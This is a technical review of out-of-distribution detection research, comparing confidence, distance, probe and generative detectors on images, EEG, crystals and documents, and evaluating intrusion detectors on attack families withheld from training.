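| Task | Best on VGG-13 | Best on the fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ID images | Softmax-based confidence | Softmax-based confidence |
| Near shifts | Energy and maximum logit | No single family |
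| Mid shifts | Energy, and distances to class averages or decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far shifts | Distances to class averages, boundaries or neighbours | Mainly residual scores |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute these differences mostly to the geometry of the features. In some networks, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages line up with the classifier's weights. Scores based on class averages and boundaries tend to do better in these networks, while reconstruction and gradient scores tend to do better in networks with looser clusters.

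They also tried to predict the best detectors from eight measurements of this geometry, fitting the predictor on results from VGG-13 networks and applying it to ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the predictor's shortlist had an AUGRC within 1.02 of the best possible on near shifts, 1.18 on mid shifts and 0.39 on far shifts. Always using CTM, a score based on class averages, gave gaps of 2.07, 3.52 and 2.40.

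This comparison overstates the predictor's usefulness, because each shortlist named about four to six detectors and was scored by its best one, while a user would still have to choose among them. Using the predictor also requires knowing whether the shift will be near, mid or far, which nobody knows in advance for an unforeseen shift. All the shifts in the study were other image datasets, so the rankings may not hold for corruptions or attacks. *TASTE* (2026) included corruptions and attacks as well as geometric changes, and also reports that performance varies substantially between types of shift.

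### When training discards the evidence

No choice of score helps much if the classifier has no features that reveal the shift, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied classifiers trained on a single visual domain, such as microscope images of tissue. All the classes share the same general look, so recognising it does not help the classifier tell them apart, and training does little to preserve that information.

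A linear model shows how this happens:

1. Let each input be x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes, a is the direction in which they differ and s is unrelated variation.
2. The network computes features Ax. Training penalises large entries in A, so the best A ignores every direction perpendicular to a.
3. A shift δ perpendicular to a changes the features by Aδ = 0. No score computed from Ax can detect it, however large δ is.

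Real networks discard less than this. In six of the eight datasets that Yang and colleagues tested, a ResNet-50's 2,048 features varied along only about as many dimensions as there were classes, but OOD images usually had more energy in the remaining directions than ID images did. Mahalanobis distance therefore worked to some extent. When set to catch 95% of images from other domains, it wrongly flagged 26% of ID images.

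The same distance computed on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model not trained on these classes, flagged only 1%. But on new classes from the same domain, DINOv2 did worse than the ResNet-50, flagging 81% of ID images compared with 70%. Its features captured the general look of an image better than the fine differences between classes.

Yang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 to predict DINOv2's features as well as the class labels. They first removed the directions that separate the classes from those features, so that the extra task would teach the network about other properties of the images. The false alarm rate fell from 26% to 14% on other domains and from 70% to 59% on new classes. The method needs no OOD examples, but DINOv2 was trained on many kinds of images, so the other domains were probably less new to it than to the ResNet-50.

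### Mahalanobis distance below chance

A distance score can also fail by rating shifted inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found an example in EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They trained classifiers on two clinical datasets, TUAB (normal or abnormal recordings) and CAUEEG (dementia, mild impairment or neither), then altered the test recordings in controlled ways, such as by changing the sampling rate, swapping channels or filtering out some frequencies.

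Mahalanobis distance detected some of the changes well, with an AUROC of up to 0.925 when the recordings used a different reference electrode. But its AUROC fell below chance with a high-pass filter, which removes slow activity, and dropped further as the filter got stronger.

| Frequencies removed | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 Hz | 0.348 | 0.263 |
| Below 4 Hz | 0.321 | 0.252 |
| Below 8 Hz | 0.285 | 0.153 |

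A plausible explanation is that removing part of the signal made the features vary less, which moved them closer to the class averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose a shift leaves the centre at (0, 0) and halves the standard deviation. The squared distance from the centre is then exponentially distributed, with mean 2 for ID inputs and 0.5 for shifted inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2. With ten dimensions, it would be about 0.02. A detector that also flagged unusually small distances could catch this shift, but it would give more false alarms if the cutoff for large distances stayed the same.

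### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the ICML version of their critique, object to all detectors built on a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes. They argue that some errors will remain however good the score is, because neither confidence nor distance shows whether the input came from a different distribution. Confidence shows whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and distance shows whether the features are unusual.

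The extended version by Li and colleagues gives examples of both kinds of error for confidence scores. Many ImageNet photographs could have several correct labels, so the classifier is unsure about them even though they are ID. Confidence scores barely separated these photographs from images of new classes, with AUROCs of around 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a class it had never seen, as about ID images.

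To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on features from labelled ID and OOD images. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. They call the remaining gap irreducible, but that is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate the images better.

The BROAD results support the main argument, because PGD produces wrong answers with high confidence and BigGAN produces artificial pictures that are easy to classify. The multi-class images are especially informative because Guille-Escuret and colleagues count them as a shift, while Li and colleagues count them as ID. Low confidence on these images is therefore a success in the first study and a false alarm in the second, although in both it reflects the ambiguity of the label.

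However, the argument shows only that these detectors cannot be relied on for every shift. Several of them scored above 0.95 on novel classes with the ViT, and the ensemble averaged 0.84 over five types of shift without any OOD examples. Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

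Perhaps the best reply is to accept the distinction and use a separate model for each job. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, could detect shift, while the classifier's confidence predicts its mistakes. Li and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because the ideal detector compares an input's probability under the OOD and ID distributions, and a generative model learns only the ID distribution. In their example, ID data are centred on 0 and OOD data on 2, both with standard deviation 1. By direct calculation, an accurate model of the ID data has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left scores 0.921, because it assigns lower probability to larger values. But, like the linear probe fitted on shift A, it would fail on the opposite shift. With OOD data centred on −2, it would score 0.079, while the accurate model would still score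 0.855.

Bomatter and Gouk tested the two-model approach on EEG. Their generative model turns noise into recordings, and their own detection method, SITN, runs the model backwards and checks whether the result looks like ordinary noise. SITN had the best AUROC for every alteration on TUAB, while the confidence scores were mostly near chance. The generative model's likelihood alone was unreliable. It had an AUROC of 0.016 when they removed frequencies above 15 Hz, because the model gave the smoother signals a higher probability even though it had not trained on them.

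They then let the classifier decline to answer when SITN flagged a recording, when confidence was low, or when either was true. They set both cutoffs using only in-distribution data. The mixed test combines the original TUAB recordings with an equal number of copies at twice the expected sampling rate.

| Reason to decline | ID only: share answered, accuracy | ID and OOD: share answered, accuracy |
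|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 80.5% | 100%, 67.5% |
| SITN flags a shift | 98.5%, 80.8% | 49.5%, 80.7% |
| Low confidence | 88.1%, 83.8% | 89.2%, 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9%, 84.1% | 43.7%, 84.1% |

BROAD also found that different scores are better at detecting different things, even when they come from the same classifier. On the ViT, the maximum softmax probability predicted mistakes on ID photographs with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for all-layer Mahalanobis distance. For detecting corruption, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.96 for Mahalanobis distance.

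The EEG result is good evidence for using two models, but SITN detected the sampling-rate change easily, with an AUROC of 0.989. When Bomatter and Gouk removed only the activity below 2 Hz, its AUROC was 0.604, so it would protect much less against that shift. All the controlled shifts changed the recordings rather than introducing new diagnoses, so the experiment does not show how well SITN would detect an unfamiliar disease.

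## When a probe succeeds and a detector fails: materials and withheld classes

Some detectors fail because the network has discarded the evidence of a shift, as described above, while others miss evidence that its features still contain. A supervised probe for shift, fitted on those features, can distinguish these cases because it can succeed only if the evidence is present. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, used such probes on networks that predict the properties of materials, where ID-only detectors did little better than guessing.

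### Fifteen detectors on crystals

Materials scientists use graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours, to screen candidate materials before paying for simulations or experiments. The candidates are often new kinds of compound, so they routinely differ from the training data. Yu and colleagues chose five prediction tasks: refractive index, shear modulus (stiffness against changes of shape), bulk modulus (stiffness against compression), the formation energy of perovskites (crystals with the formula ABX₃) and the highest frequency at which a crystal vibrates (the phonon task).

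They divided the materials by 15 rules. Six concern composition, such as whether a crystal contains oxygen, and nine concern structure, such as whether it is cubic. For each rule, they used the larger group as ID data and the smaller group as OOD data, and trained the networks only on the ID group. They excluded groups of fewer than 50 materials and used four types of network, which gave 264 settings.

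All 15 detectors score materials using features from the network's last hidden layer, mostly by distance or density. Confidence scores based on class probabilities have no equivalent here, because these networks output a single number. The best detector, which compares a material's features with those of the most similar training material, had an average AUROC of 0.531. The worst averaged 0.496, and every detector's median was within 0.01 of chance. On two of the tasks, Yu and colleagues also divided the materials in other ways, such as withholding clusters of similar crystals, but Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours stayed within about 0.05 of chance.

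The linear probe averaged only 0.543, with a median of 0.500, but it exceeded 0.55 in 16% of settings and 0.97 in eight settings. Seven of those eight used the oxygen or halogen rule, on either refractive index or shear modulus.

The detectors were somewhat better at predicting the network's errors. Yu and colleagues discarded the predictions that each detector rated most unusual and measured how fast the remaining error fell. On a scale where discarding predictions at random gets 0 and discarding the worst ones first gets 1, eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. A detector can therefore be close to useless for telling the two groups of materials apart and still help a little in deciding which predictions to trust.

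### What a cross-validated probe measures

Yu and colleagues tested each probe by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the materials at random into five parts and tests each part once, using a probe trained on the other four. The probe for the oxygen rule was therefore trained on labelled crystals with and without oxygen, then tested on other crystals of both kinds. Its score shows what a linear classifier can decode from the features, but not whether a deployed detector would catch that shift without labels. The paper calls the probes "diagnostic ceilings, not deployable detectors".

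The benchmark does not measure a protocol gap for the probes either. Measuring one would require fitting a probe on one rule and testing it on another, but each rule has its own networks, and a probe fitted on one network's features cannot simply be applied to another's.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how far a usable detector can fall short of such a ceiling. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A probe fitted on labelled hamsters might well have separated them from porcupines.

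*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) had earlier used two supervised classifiers as ceilings to locate the source of a detector's errors. Garrepalli trained networks on some classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and withheld the rest, then fitted a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to separate known from withheld classes using each network's features. He repeated this with a network trained on every class.

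| AUROC on withheld classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, no withheld examples used | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Random forest on the same features | 0.905 | 0.803 |
| Random forest, network trained on every class | 0.987 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, a detector could thus gain up to about 0.13 from a better score and another 0.08 from better features. These figures depend on how good the random forest is, because a probe's performance is only a lower bound on the evidence the features contain. The low value in the bottom right corner suggests that the forest missed some of that evidence.

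The same caution applies to materials. In the phonon task, the balanced test sets average 98 materials on each side. If the probes used only those, each had about 157 examples to learn from and up to 256 features, so it could easily miss a weak signal. A probe's score is meant to be an upper limit for the detectors, but it can fall below theirs, as on bulk modulus, where the linear probe averaged 0.494 and the best detector 0.505.

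### Method bottlenecks and encoder bottlenecks

Yu and colleagues use the probes to sort the five tasks by cause of failure. A task has a "method bottleneck" if the linear probe averages at least 0.55 and beats the detectors by at least 0.05, which suggests that better detectors would help. It has an "encoder bottleneck" if the probe averages below 0.55, in which case the network would need better features. A task is "mixed" if the probe averages at least 0.55 but beats the detectors by less than 0.05.

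| Task | Mean of 15 detectors | Best single detector | Linear probe | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.522 | 0.569 | 0.599 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.600 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.494 | Encoder |
| Perovskites | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 | Encoder |
| Phonons | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.499 | Encoder |

The method label depends on comparing the probe with the average detector. Against the best detector, the probe's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.031 on refractive index and from 0.076 to 0.040 on shear modulus, so both tasks become "mixed". Yu and colleagues report both comparisons. Comparing with the best detector seems fairer, because nobody would deploy the average of 15 detectors when one is consistently better.

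However, averaging over a whole task also hides real failures. Yu and colleagues refitted each linear probe 100 times with shuffled labels to see how high it could score by luck. The real labels beat all 100 shuffles in 16 of the 56 refractive-index settings and 16 of the 60 shear-modulus settings. If the probe's lead over the best detector came entirely from those settings, it would average about 0.11 there for refractive index and 0.15 for shear modulus. The features probably hold evidence that the detectors miss, but only under a few of the rules.

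On the other three tasks, the probes almost never beat all their shuffles. Yu and colleagues give a physical explanation. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements are present, so a network that predicts it well has to represent them. Bulk modulus depends mostly on average bond stiffness and density, so a network can predict it while discarding most of the chemical information. In support, they show that the probes stay near chance on these tasks even when the elements in the ID and OOD groups differ substantially.

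Some of the paper's figures make the encoder label less certain. The shear and bulk modulus tasks each contain 10,987 materials, apparently the same ones. When one type of network was trained without halogen compounds, its shear modulus error on them rose from 0.071 to 0.266. For bulk modulus, its error was 0.060 on ID materials and 0.059 on the halogen compounds. It would be surprising if a network could predict an unseen chemical family that well. Halogen compounds also tend to be easier to compress than oxides and metals, so the predicted bulk modulus alone should partly separate them.

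Two of the structural rules are also identical. The "cubic" rule selects crystals with symmetry numbers from 195 to 230, and the "high symmetry" rule selects those at 195 or above, where the numbering also stops at 230. The two rules give the same errors for this network on bulk modulus, but on shear modulus the OOD error is 0.119 under one and 0.081 under the other, a much larger gap than variation between training runs would explain. Some groups may therefore not contain the materials their names imply. This could partly explain the near-chance averages, so the splits need checking before anyone redesigns a network because of an encoder label.

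Even a correctly built group may not be much of a shift. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's error was no higher on the OOD group than on the ID group. Highly symmetric crystals often lie near the middle of the training data, and in several settings their average composition was closer to the ID average than a random ID sample's was. In the 153 settings where the error was higher on the OOD group, the best detector's AUROC rose by about 0.18 with each doubling of the error ratio, according to the fitted line. Users can't predict from this relation whether detection will work, because measuring the error requires the correct answers for the OOD materials.

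### A supposedly unseen class

When a probe succeeds and a detector fails, the benchmark may also be at fault, as in the case from *Decodable but Not Detectable* mentioned earlier, which used scanned documents. The detector switches off random sets of a network's attention heads, records how the network's output features change, and measures the Mahalanobis distance of those changes from the ID data. With memos as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, while a supervised linear classifier fitted on the same measurements scored 1.000.

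The network's training data and the detector's fitting data both included memos. A detector that measures distance from familiar documents therefore correctly treated memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted that as a failure. The author then removed memos from the training data and trained new networks.

| | Head-masking detector | Mahalanobis on features | Nearest neighbours | Supervised classifier |
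|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed, network retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The supervised classifier got slightly worse after the correction. Training a network to recognise memos pushes them into their own cluster, so a linear classifier can pick them out perfectly, but a class the network has never seen usually overlaps the others a little.

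Familiarity alone would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.326. Simple algebra explains the difference. Suppose someone fits a detector on ten classes of equal size, then treats each class in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. For any two classes, the AUROC of the first against the second and the AUROC of the second against the first add up to 1. The ten results therefore average exactly 0.5, and unless they are all equal, some are lower. Which classes fall below 0.5 depends only on which lie closest to the centre of the data.

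The paper's later experiments fit this well. In 20 settings where image classes leaked into the fitting data in the same way, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.25 to 0.76 but averaged 0.499.

### Testing for leaked classes

The author derived a test from the memo case, and it needs no retraining. The test flags an OOD class as a suspected leak if a supervised linear classifier separates the class from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the better of two ID-only detectors (Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours) scores below 0.65.

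To validate the test, the author used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. In 20 settings, the supposedly OOD class was in the detector's fitting data. Another 20 used the same networks and classes but removed that class from the fitting data. The last 12 used images from other datasets.

| | Settings | Supervised classifier | Better ID-only detector | Flagged as leaks |
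|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class in the fitting data | 20 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| Same class removed from the fitting data | 20 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

The sensitivity is 18/20 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.97) and the specificity is 31/32 (0.84 to 0.99). These intervals may be too narrow for other benchmarks, because all 52 settings share four networks. Both misses involved cats in CIFAR-10, which lie near the edge of the data, so even a detector fitted on them scores them as somewhat unusual. The false alarm involved a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets contain similar objects, so detectors separate them poorly even without a leak.

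The pairs of settings with and without the class are the best evidence, since only the detector's fitting data changed. They also suggest a more reliable check than fixed cutoffs. An auditor can remove the suspected class from the fitting data, refit the detector and see whether the AUROC jumps. A higher AUROC still isn't a fair estimate of performance on a truly new class, because the network has trained on the removed class and learned features that set it apart. Anyone who reports a held-out class should say whether they withheld it from the detector, the network or both.

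The author then ran the test on 24 common pairs of ID and OOD image datasets. It flagged one, the same CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair as before, which has no leak. The author trained the networks and fitted the detectors on ID data alone, so the audit mostly measures how often the test gives false alarms and cannot show how common such leaks are in published results. When applied to the network's ordinary features, as the author recommends, the test also caught the original memo leak in only two of five training runs.

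The test could give more false alarms in other fields. Yu and colleagues found settings where the probe was close to perfect and the best detector was close to chance, even though their networks had never trained on the OOD group. The test would treat that result as a sign of leakage.

Correcting the leak greatly reduced the gap between supervised and ID-only detection but did not close it. Across 19 clean settings with images, text and documents, the supervised classifier scored from about 0.87 to 1.00. The best detector was usually within 0.10 of it, and the two were practically equal on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The largest gap, 0.29, was on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, so "decodable but not detectable" describes this hardest case better than the typical one.

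Part of the remaining gap arises because ID data alone don't show which directions matter for detection. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so small differences in a direction where ID data barely vary can count for a lot. These small variances are also the hardest to estimate accurately. In four settings the author examined, 9% to 27% of the separation measured by Mahalanobis distance came from directions that carried at most 0.5% of the actual shift. Making the distance more like Euclidean distance raised the detector's AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08, but lowered it slightly in some.

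An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gap grows as the OOD data get closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. The author retracted this claim after noticing that closeness had been measured by a detector's AUROC, which is also used to calculate the gap. With an independent measure of closeness, the correlation was −0.035.

### When the score has no stable direction

Withholding a class from both the network and the detector removes the leak, but the detector's AUROC can still fall below chance. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) withheld each class of three ten-class image datasets in turn and fitted ID-only detectors on the other nine, without class labels. The detectors were nearest neighbours, isolation forest and local outlier factor, applied to either raw pixels or the features of an autoencoder trained on the same nine classes.

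They calculated three quantities:

- Class mixing is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. With ten equal classes scattered at random, it would be about 0.90.
- The inversion rate is the share of withheld classes with an AUROC below 0.5.
- Direction instability is 1 minus the share of classes on the more common side of chance, where results within 0.05 of chance count for neither side. If all classes score clearly above chance, it is 0.

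| Dataset and features | Class mixing | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Imagenette, autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The algebra from the memo case explains why the inversion rate is so close to one half. If the withheld class overlaps heavily with the others, a detector fitted without it gives almost the same scores as one fitted on all ten classes. The AUROCs must then average about 0.5, with some classes above that and some below.

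Reversing the score does not help, because it would raise the AUROC from 0.3 to 0.7 for one class but lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 for another, and nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will turn up. Choosing the direction after seeing the withheld class would be a form of oracle selection. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that class splits are poorly posed as a general test of anomaly detection when mixing and direction instability are both high. The result then mainly shows where each class happens to lie among the others.

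The failures could be due to weak detectors rather than a flawed test, since people easily tell a ship from a frog and pixel distances are a poor way to compare photographs. Better features do help. In Garrepalli's experiments, a network was trained with labels for some CIFAR-10 classes, and its maximum logit reached 0.776 on the withheld ones. But local outlier factor scored 0.443 on the same features, so good features don't guarantee a stable direction for every score.

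Ascárate and colleagues make a stronger argument about detection without class labels. If the normal data include ships, frogs and trucks, nothing in them indicates that a deer is an anomaly while a frog in an unusual pose is not. A detector might reasonably rate the frog as stranger. The test becomes clearer if the classes are well separated in the chosen features, or if the detector has class labels to indicate which differences matter.

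Their mixing index is a useful but rough warning. It is based on six combinations of dataset and features, and on Fashion-MNIST the inversion rate rises from 0.03 with pixels to 0.23 with autoencoder features while the mixing hardly changes. The index also cannot find leaks like those in the memo case. When *Decodable but Not Detectable* applied it to the 52 validation settings, the index separated leaked settings from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.52, against 0.995 for the paper's own test. A leaked class usually forms a tidy cluster, so its examples' neighbours belong to the same class and the index stays low.

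### Reading an AUROC below chance

An AUROC slightly below 0.5 may be only noise. For a detector with no ability to separate ID from OOD examples, the standard deviation of the AUROC is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), where m and n are the numbers of ID and OOD examples. With 98 on each side, as in the phonon task, this is about 0.04, so noise could easily produce 0.45. With 1,000 images of a withheld CIFAR-10 class and 9,000 others, it is about 0.01, so 0.45 would be too low to attribute to noise.

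If the value is too low to be noise, the first things to check are the network's training list and the detector's fitting data. If the withheld class appears in either, the benchmark needs correcting. Otherwise, withholding other classes in the same way shows whether the problem is general. If results are well above chance for some classes and well below it for others, the detector's score on those features doesn't consistently rank withheld classes as more unusual than familiar ones, or as less. If results are below chance for nearly all classes, the score's sign may be reversed, or the shift may make inputs look more typical, as filtering did to the EEG recordings.

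## Network and face-recognition attacks: withholding whole attack types

When researchers withhold an image class, the remaining classes do not determine which differences should count as anomalies. The distinction is clearer in security data, where a detector should flag any attack and accept any harmless activity, however unfamiliar either is. The detectors in this section are therefore meant to identify malicious activity when the data shift, rather than to detect the shift itself. Network attacks, face-recognition attacks, and some malicious prompts are also labeled by type, so a researcher can remove every example of one type from training and test on it.

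In this field, an ID-only detector learns only from harmless data and treats anything unusual as a possible attack. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) criticises that assumption. A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about, but the resulting behaviour may not be new, so a withheld attack label does not always represent a new pattern.

### New attacks and rare attacks

The NSL-KDD comparison described earlier comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, which is about the hijacking of cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. The paper uses NSL-KDD as a substitute because no public dataset of such attacks exists. Accuracy fell from at least 0.996 on a random split of the training file to between 0.77 and 0.80 on the official test file, a drop of 0.19 to 0.23.

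The table shows how much of this gap new attacks can explain. It gives recall on individual attack types for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees and the most accurate of the six classifiers tested.

| Attack type | Examples in training | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| neptune, smurf, satan | Many | 0.99–1.00 |
| guess_passwd | 53 | 0.00 |
| warezmaster | 20 | 0.24 |
| saint | None | 0.99 |
| mscan | None | 0.66 |
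| apache2 | None | 0.59 |
| processtable | None | 0.32 |
| mailbomb, snmpguess, snmpgetattack | None | 0.00 |

XGBoost missed 4,119 attacks. Password guessing (guess_passwd), a known type, accounts for 1,231 of them, while the three new types it never detected account for 802. Catching all the password guessing would have raised XGBoost's accuracy from 80.5% to 85.9%, compared with 84.0% for catching all three new types.

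A second calculation shows that new attack types cannot explain the whole gap. *Jev-IDS* (2026) uses a sample of the same test file in which 300 of 1,126 attacks (27%) belong to types absent from training. If XGBoost had missed all of these attacks and caught all the others, its recall would have been about 0.73. Its actual recall was 0.68, even though it caught nearly all the saint attacks and most of the mscan attacks, two of the new types.

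The random split hides failures on rare attack types because it keeps those types rare in the test data. Password guessing makes up about 1 in 2,400 rows of the training file, so missing all of it would barely change the accuracy on a random split, but it makes up 1 in 18 rows of the official test file. The paper acknowledges that detection also fails on known types with few training examples. The gap therefore combines the effects of new attacks, rare attacks and a changed mix of attacks. The result for saint also shows that a new type can be easy to detect, presumably because saint probes networks in much the same way as satan, which is common in training.

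### Near-copies without new attacks

A large gap can also appear when the test contains no new attacks. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) uses measurements and logs from a laboratory power grid. The data come in 15 files, each containing at least 36 of the same 37 scenarios, so withholding whole files tests a detector on new recordings of familiar events.

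They trained LightGBM, another ensemble of decision trees, to distinguish attacks from natural events. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which each combine precision and recall. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| | Random split of rows | Whole files withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows with a near-copy in training | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.905 | 0.594 |

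The loss of 0.31 has nothing to do with new attack types, though it is as striking as the one on NSL-KDD. Adjusting the model's settings for withheld files recovered only 0.009. Near-copies were almost always within ten rows of each other in the same file, and 71% were adjacent. The advantage of having a similar row in training faded quickly with distance, and the fitted curve predicted the scores of five other splits to within 0.02. This is good evidence that near-copies caused most of the loss, though withholding a file also removes anything else specific to that recording.

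Islam and Shihavuddin also simulated two power grids, in which no test row had a near-copy in the training data. Withholding whole days lowered the score by only 0.009 on one grid and 0.026 on the other.

Withholding recording sessions does not always lower the overall score. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) compared a random split with withheld sessions on traffic from internet-connected devices. With addresses removed from the inputs, LightGBM caught 93.7% of attacks under the random split and 79.7% with sessions withheld. Macro-F1 was about 88% in both cases because the random split also produced more false alarms. With only features that describe traffic behaviour, macro-F1 was higher with sessions withheld, at 92.6% against 88.7%. The higher score varied by about 8 points across three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

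Some shortcuts still work on sessions the model has not seen. Each kind of attack in this dataset was recorded in its own period, so a model can recognise an attack by its date. Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's macro-F1 to 99.3% even with whole sessions withheld, because other sessions of the same attack fell in the same period. Deleting the timestamps or withholding the attack type removes this shortcut.

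### Withholding one family of network attacks at a time

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, separated duplication from novelty more carefully. He first removed exact duplicates, which made up 18% of the network connections in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. He then withheld each of six attack families in turn, retrained every supervised detector on the other five, and set each threshold to give false alarms on 1% of harmless connections.

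The supervised detectors were a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). The ID-only detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, learned only from harmless traffic. The table gives the percentage of each withheld attack family caught, averaged over five runs.

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
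|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Brute force | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

When no family was withheld, all four supervised detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks, so the protocol gap ranges from 24 to 77 points. Near-copies from the same session could inflate the 99.9% figure, so Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic. They still caught 96% to 99.8% of known attacks, so most of the gap in this dataset comes from withholding the family.

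DDoS attacks flood a target from many machines, and DoS attacks overload it from one. All four supervised detectors caught DDoS after training on DoS, probably because the traffic looks similar. But the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS attacks after training on DDoS. How new an attack type is to a detector therefore depends on what the detector learned from other attacks, and can't be judged from labels alone.

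Results also varied by chance between runs. The random forest caught over 80% of withheld port scans in two runs and under 26% in the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of withheld botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The botnet test contains only 221 connections per run and the web-attack test only 32, so their results are especially uncertain.

These detectors look much better when measured by AUROC. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on withheld port scans but caught only 10% of them, and the isolation forest averaged 0.878 over the six families but caught about 10%. Harmless traffic includes many odd connections, and an attack must look stranger than nearly all of them to be among the top 1%. This is also why the ID-only detectors did so badly here, even though all the attacks were equally new to them.

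Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones. When the alterations were kept within a moderate limit, every supervised detector still caught at least 90.9% of them, so this test would have hidden most of the detectors' failures on new attacks. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest caught 83% of withheld families on average, XGBoost 71% and the 1D-CNN 29%. The two tree ensembles missed mainly port scans and web attacks. The results differed between the datasets, but the detectors ranked in the same order.

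### Using known attacks to learn what is normal

Supervised detectors do not always beat ID-only ones on withheld attacks. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) withheld two attack types, Heartbleed and SQL injection, from a different network dataset, Lycos2017. Heartbleed exploits a bug in encryption software, and SQL injection sends database commands through a website. The table gives AUROC.

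| Detector | 11 known types, mean | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised neural network | 0.9996 | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Autoencoder, harmless data only | 0.857 | 0.995 | 0.686 |
| CLAD | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The supervised network averaged 0.534 on the two withheld types, but it detected SQL injection far better than Heartbleed. Two other kinds of web attack remained in training, which probably helped it recognise SQL injection. It rated Heartbleed as safer than nearly all harmless traffic. The linear probe fitted on shift A made the same kind of error when tested on C. The autoencoder detected Heartbleed better than SQL injection.

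CLAD, the researchers' own method, trains on known attacks but does not try to learn what they have in common. Its network maps each connection to a point on a sphere, and training pulls harmless connections together and pushes known attacks away from them. The detector then flags connections far from the average harmless direction. The known attacks help define what is normal, much as the outliers do in Outlier Exposure. CLAD scores very well, but the test withheld only two attack types, and Heartbleed is very rare. Zaro found only 11 Heartbleed connections in CIC-IDS2017 and left them out.

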